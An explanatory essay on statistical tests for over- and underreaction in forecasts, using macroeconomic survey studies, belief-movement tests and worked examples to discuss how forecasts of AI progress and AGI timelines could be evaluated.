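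For a fast-growing quantity, this test should use growth rates, because exponential growth bias can look like underreaction in forecasts of levels. Suppose a forecaster adds each year's growth instead of compounding it, and correctly raises her growth forecast from 40% to 50% a year for five years. Starting from 100, her level forecast rises from 300 to 350, when it should rise from 538 to 759. It moves far too little, even though she reacted correctly to the news about growth.

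### Individuals who overreact and averages that underreact

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, ran the regression on two American surveys of professional forecasters, each with about 40 participants at a time. They used 22 series of forecasts about a year ahead, including output, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, with the longest series running from 1968 to 2016. They estimated the slope once for the average forecast and once for the individual forecasts.

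| | Slope for the average forecast | Slope for individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal GDP | +0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | +0.71 | −0.16 |
| Ten-year government bond rate (one of two surveys) | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | +0.82 | +0.34 |

The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and statistically significant at the 5% level in 9 of those. The slope for individual forecasts was negative in 14 series, and significant in 8 of those. The same forecasters therefore overreacted individually in most series but underreacted as a group. In some series, such as unemployment and short-term interest rates, individuals underreacted too.

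This is possible because forecasters see different information. Suppose each one gets her own noisy clue about next year's growth, and on average only a quarter of the change a clue suggests actually happens. A clue that suggests a rise of 16 points should then move her forecast by 4 points. She overreacts by half, about as much as Bordalo and colleagues estimated, and moves it by 6. On average, the outcome falls 2 points short of her forecast, so her slope is −2/6, or −0.33.

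If growth actually rises by 16 points, individual clues are too high or too low, but they average 16 across a large group because the noise cancels. The average forecast rises by 6 points, and the outcome is 10 points higher. The slope for the average forecast is 10/6, or +1.67, because each person overreacted to her own clue but didn't react to anyone else's.

The median of an expert panel may therefore respond too slowly to AI progress even if every member overreacts to what she sees. Urging the members to react more strongly would improve the average while making most of their own forecasts worse. This depends on the members having private information. If everyone watches the same benchmark results, the noise is shared and doesn't cancel, so the average will overreact too. AI forecasters probably share more of their information than the economists did, but the published medians don't show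 how much.

Mistakes in recording the forecasts could produce a negative slope by themselves. If a forecaster types a number 5 points too high, her revision is 5 points too high and her forecast error is 5 points too low. Bordalo and colleagues dealt with this by comparing the revision for one quarter with the forecast error for a different quarter, and the slopes were still clearly negative.

The forecast horizon also seems to matter. Bordalo and colleagues cite studies in which analysts overreacted when forecasting companies' long-term earnings growth, and one in which they underreacted when forecasting earnings a year ahead. A person could likewise be too slow to raise her forecast of next year's AI test scores and too quick to change her predicted date for AGI, so a study of AI forecasts should analyze the two kinds of question separately.

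### Underreaction that turns into overreaction

A single habit can also make forecasts understate a change at first and overstate it later. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, examined how output and its forecasts respond to news about oil supply that raises the real price of oil by 10%. Output falls slowly, reaching its lowest point after nearly 12 quarters. When the news arrived, the average forecast for a year ahead fell by only 0.1%, but output a year later was down 0.3%. After about 12 quarters the error reversed, and forecasters expected output to stay lower than it did.

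According to Cai, the simplest explanation is that forecasters expect a shock's current effect to continue. They therefore underestimate its future effect while it is still building and overestimate it once it has started to fade. The effect on consumer prices was largest immediately and then faded, so forecasters overreacted from the start.

In an invented example, a new AI technique temporarily raises growth, and a forecaster each year expects that year's extra growth to continue unchanged.

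| Year | Extra growth (points) | Forecast made a year earlier | Error | Revision behind the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | +4 | +2 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | +4 | +4 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | −2 | +4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | −4 | −2 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | −4 | −4 |

She uses the same method throughout, but she seems to underestimate fast growth in the first three years and to extend trends too far in the last three. COVID-19 forecasters whose predictions were too low at the start of a wave and too high at its peak may have been doing something similar.

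The regression on revisions would not show the switch. Its slope for these six years is +0.75, which indicates underreaction, because she is also slow to lower her forecasts after the peak. To see the switch, a researcher has to sort the errors by how long ago the push to growth began, as Cai does. That is hard to do for AI, because people still disagree about whether the 2024 speed-up had a single cause and whether it has peaked.

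### Whether people change their minds too much

Many AI forecasts are probabilities, such as a 30% chance that AI will pass some milestone by a given date. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test for these that doesn't require knowing what the right probability was, or even how the question turned out. It uses two quantities:

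movement = sum of the squared changes in the probability

uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

Uncertainty is greatest when a person assigns a probability of 50%, where it is 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. If she uses information correctly, the expected movement in her beliefs equals the expected reduction in her uncertainty, so her beliefs should move a lot on average only if she also becomes much more certain.

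The proof is short. When a probability changes from p to q, a little algebra gives

movement − reduction in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

A rational person can't expect her probability to rise or fall, because if she did, she would change it now. So the average of p − q is zero whatever p is, and the average of the whole expression is zero too.

Suppose someone's probability for an AI milestone goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and then to 50%. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04, so her movement is 0.22. Her uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.25, a reduction of −0.04. Her excess movement is her movement minus this reduction, 0.22 − (−0.04), or 0.26.

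This one path proves very little, because the equality holds only on average. She may have received three pieces of real news that happened to conflict. If the question is later settled, the last step from 50% to 0% or 100% adds 0.25 to her movement, for a total of 0.47, while someone starting at 30% should expect 0.21. But a formula in the 2019 working paper by Augenblick and Rabin implies only that a rational person's total will exceed about 2.5 at most 5% of the time. (That limit is cautious, and the true one is probably lower.)

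A forecast path with too little movement is even weaker evidence. As months pass without a milestone, a forecaster is right to lower the probability of reaching it this year in many small steps.

With many paths, researchers can test whether the average excess is zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend, as a rule of thumb, running this test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3, which would take about 14 paths like the one above. They applied the test to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters moved their probabilities 20% more than the reduction in their uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second half. Random slips in reporting also add movement, but they would have to be implausibly large to explain the result.

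Unless researchers know the correct probabilities, they can't tell from excess movement whether a person exaggerated the latest news or neglected what she already knew. The test also misses some errors. Even an unjustified change from exactly 50% adds zero to the measure, and someone who starts with a bad probability but revises it sensibly will usually pass.

Opposite errors can also cancel out, as when markets move too much early on and too little later, a pattern Augenblick and colleagues found. A study of AI forecasts would therefore have to separate questions that are about to be settled from those that won't be settled for years.

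### Dates need a range

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are harder to test than probability forecasts because dates, unlike probabilities, have no fixed range. For such forecasts, Augenblick and Rabin show that if the forecaster is rational, squared changes in the expected date should on average equal the fall in the forecast's variance. Researchers therefore also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was, since even large swings in the date could be rational if that uncertainty was high enough.

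The squared changes in Kokotajlo's median date for AGI between 2021 and April 2026 add up to about 12. If the standard deviation of his forecast fell from 5 years to 3.6 in that time, the variance fell from 25 to 13, and he moved about as much as he should have. If it stayed at 5 years, he moved too much, though one person's record is again weak evidence. (The rule is for averages, so applying it to medians is only approximate.)

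### What stands in the way for AI

Running the test on probabilities would require each forecaster's history, since a forecasting site's median can shift because people changed their minds or because people joined or left. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related idea to questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, but it tests whether language models stick too closely to their initial beliefs as they reason, not how people react to news about AI.

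The regression needs repeated forecasts of the same outcome by the same people, and enough outcomes to compare them with. Bordalo and colleagues used 48 years of data on nominal GDP and estimated a slope of 0.56 for the average forecast, with a standard error of 0.21. With similar noise, five years of data would give a standard error of about 0.65, which is too large to distinguish a slope of that size from zero.

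The test on probabilities also needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who exaggerated each piece of news by 20%. The test detected the exaggeration 10% of the time with 10 paths, 23% with 30 and 62% with 100.

A hundred questions about AI provide much less evidence than a hundred unrelated ones, because they all depend on the same course of AI progress. A single strong model can raise scores in programming, mathematics and computer use together, and everyone who expected slower progress is then wrong on all of those questions at once. If the errors on 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.1 with each other, their average would be no more precise than that of about nine independent questions. Adding forecasters helps even less, since they are all predicting the same outcomes.

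Overlapping forecasts also make a sample look larger than it is. A panel that forecasts growth over the coming year every quarter for five years produces 20 forecasts but covers only five separate years. One surprising data release affects up to four of the forecast errors.

Definitions also change between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who had perfectly forecast GPT-5's time horizon on METR's old tasks would have been off by 55% on the new ones, and this error would appear in the regression as a failure to react to news. Researchers could limit this problem by continuing to test models on the old tasks as well as the new ones, at least until the models solve nearly all the old ones. For questions about AGI, they would have to keep the wording fixed for years, even after people had thought of better definitions.
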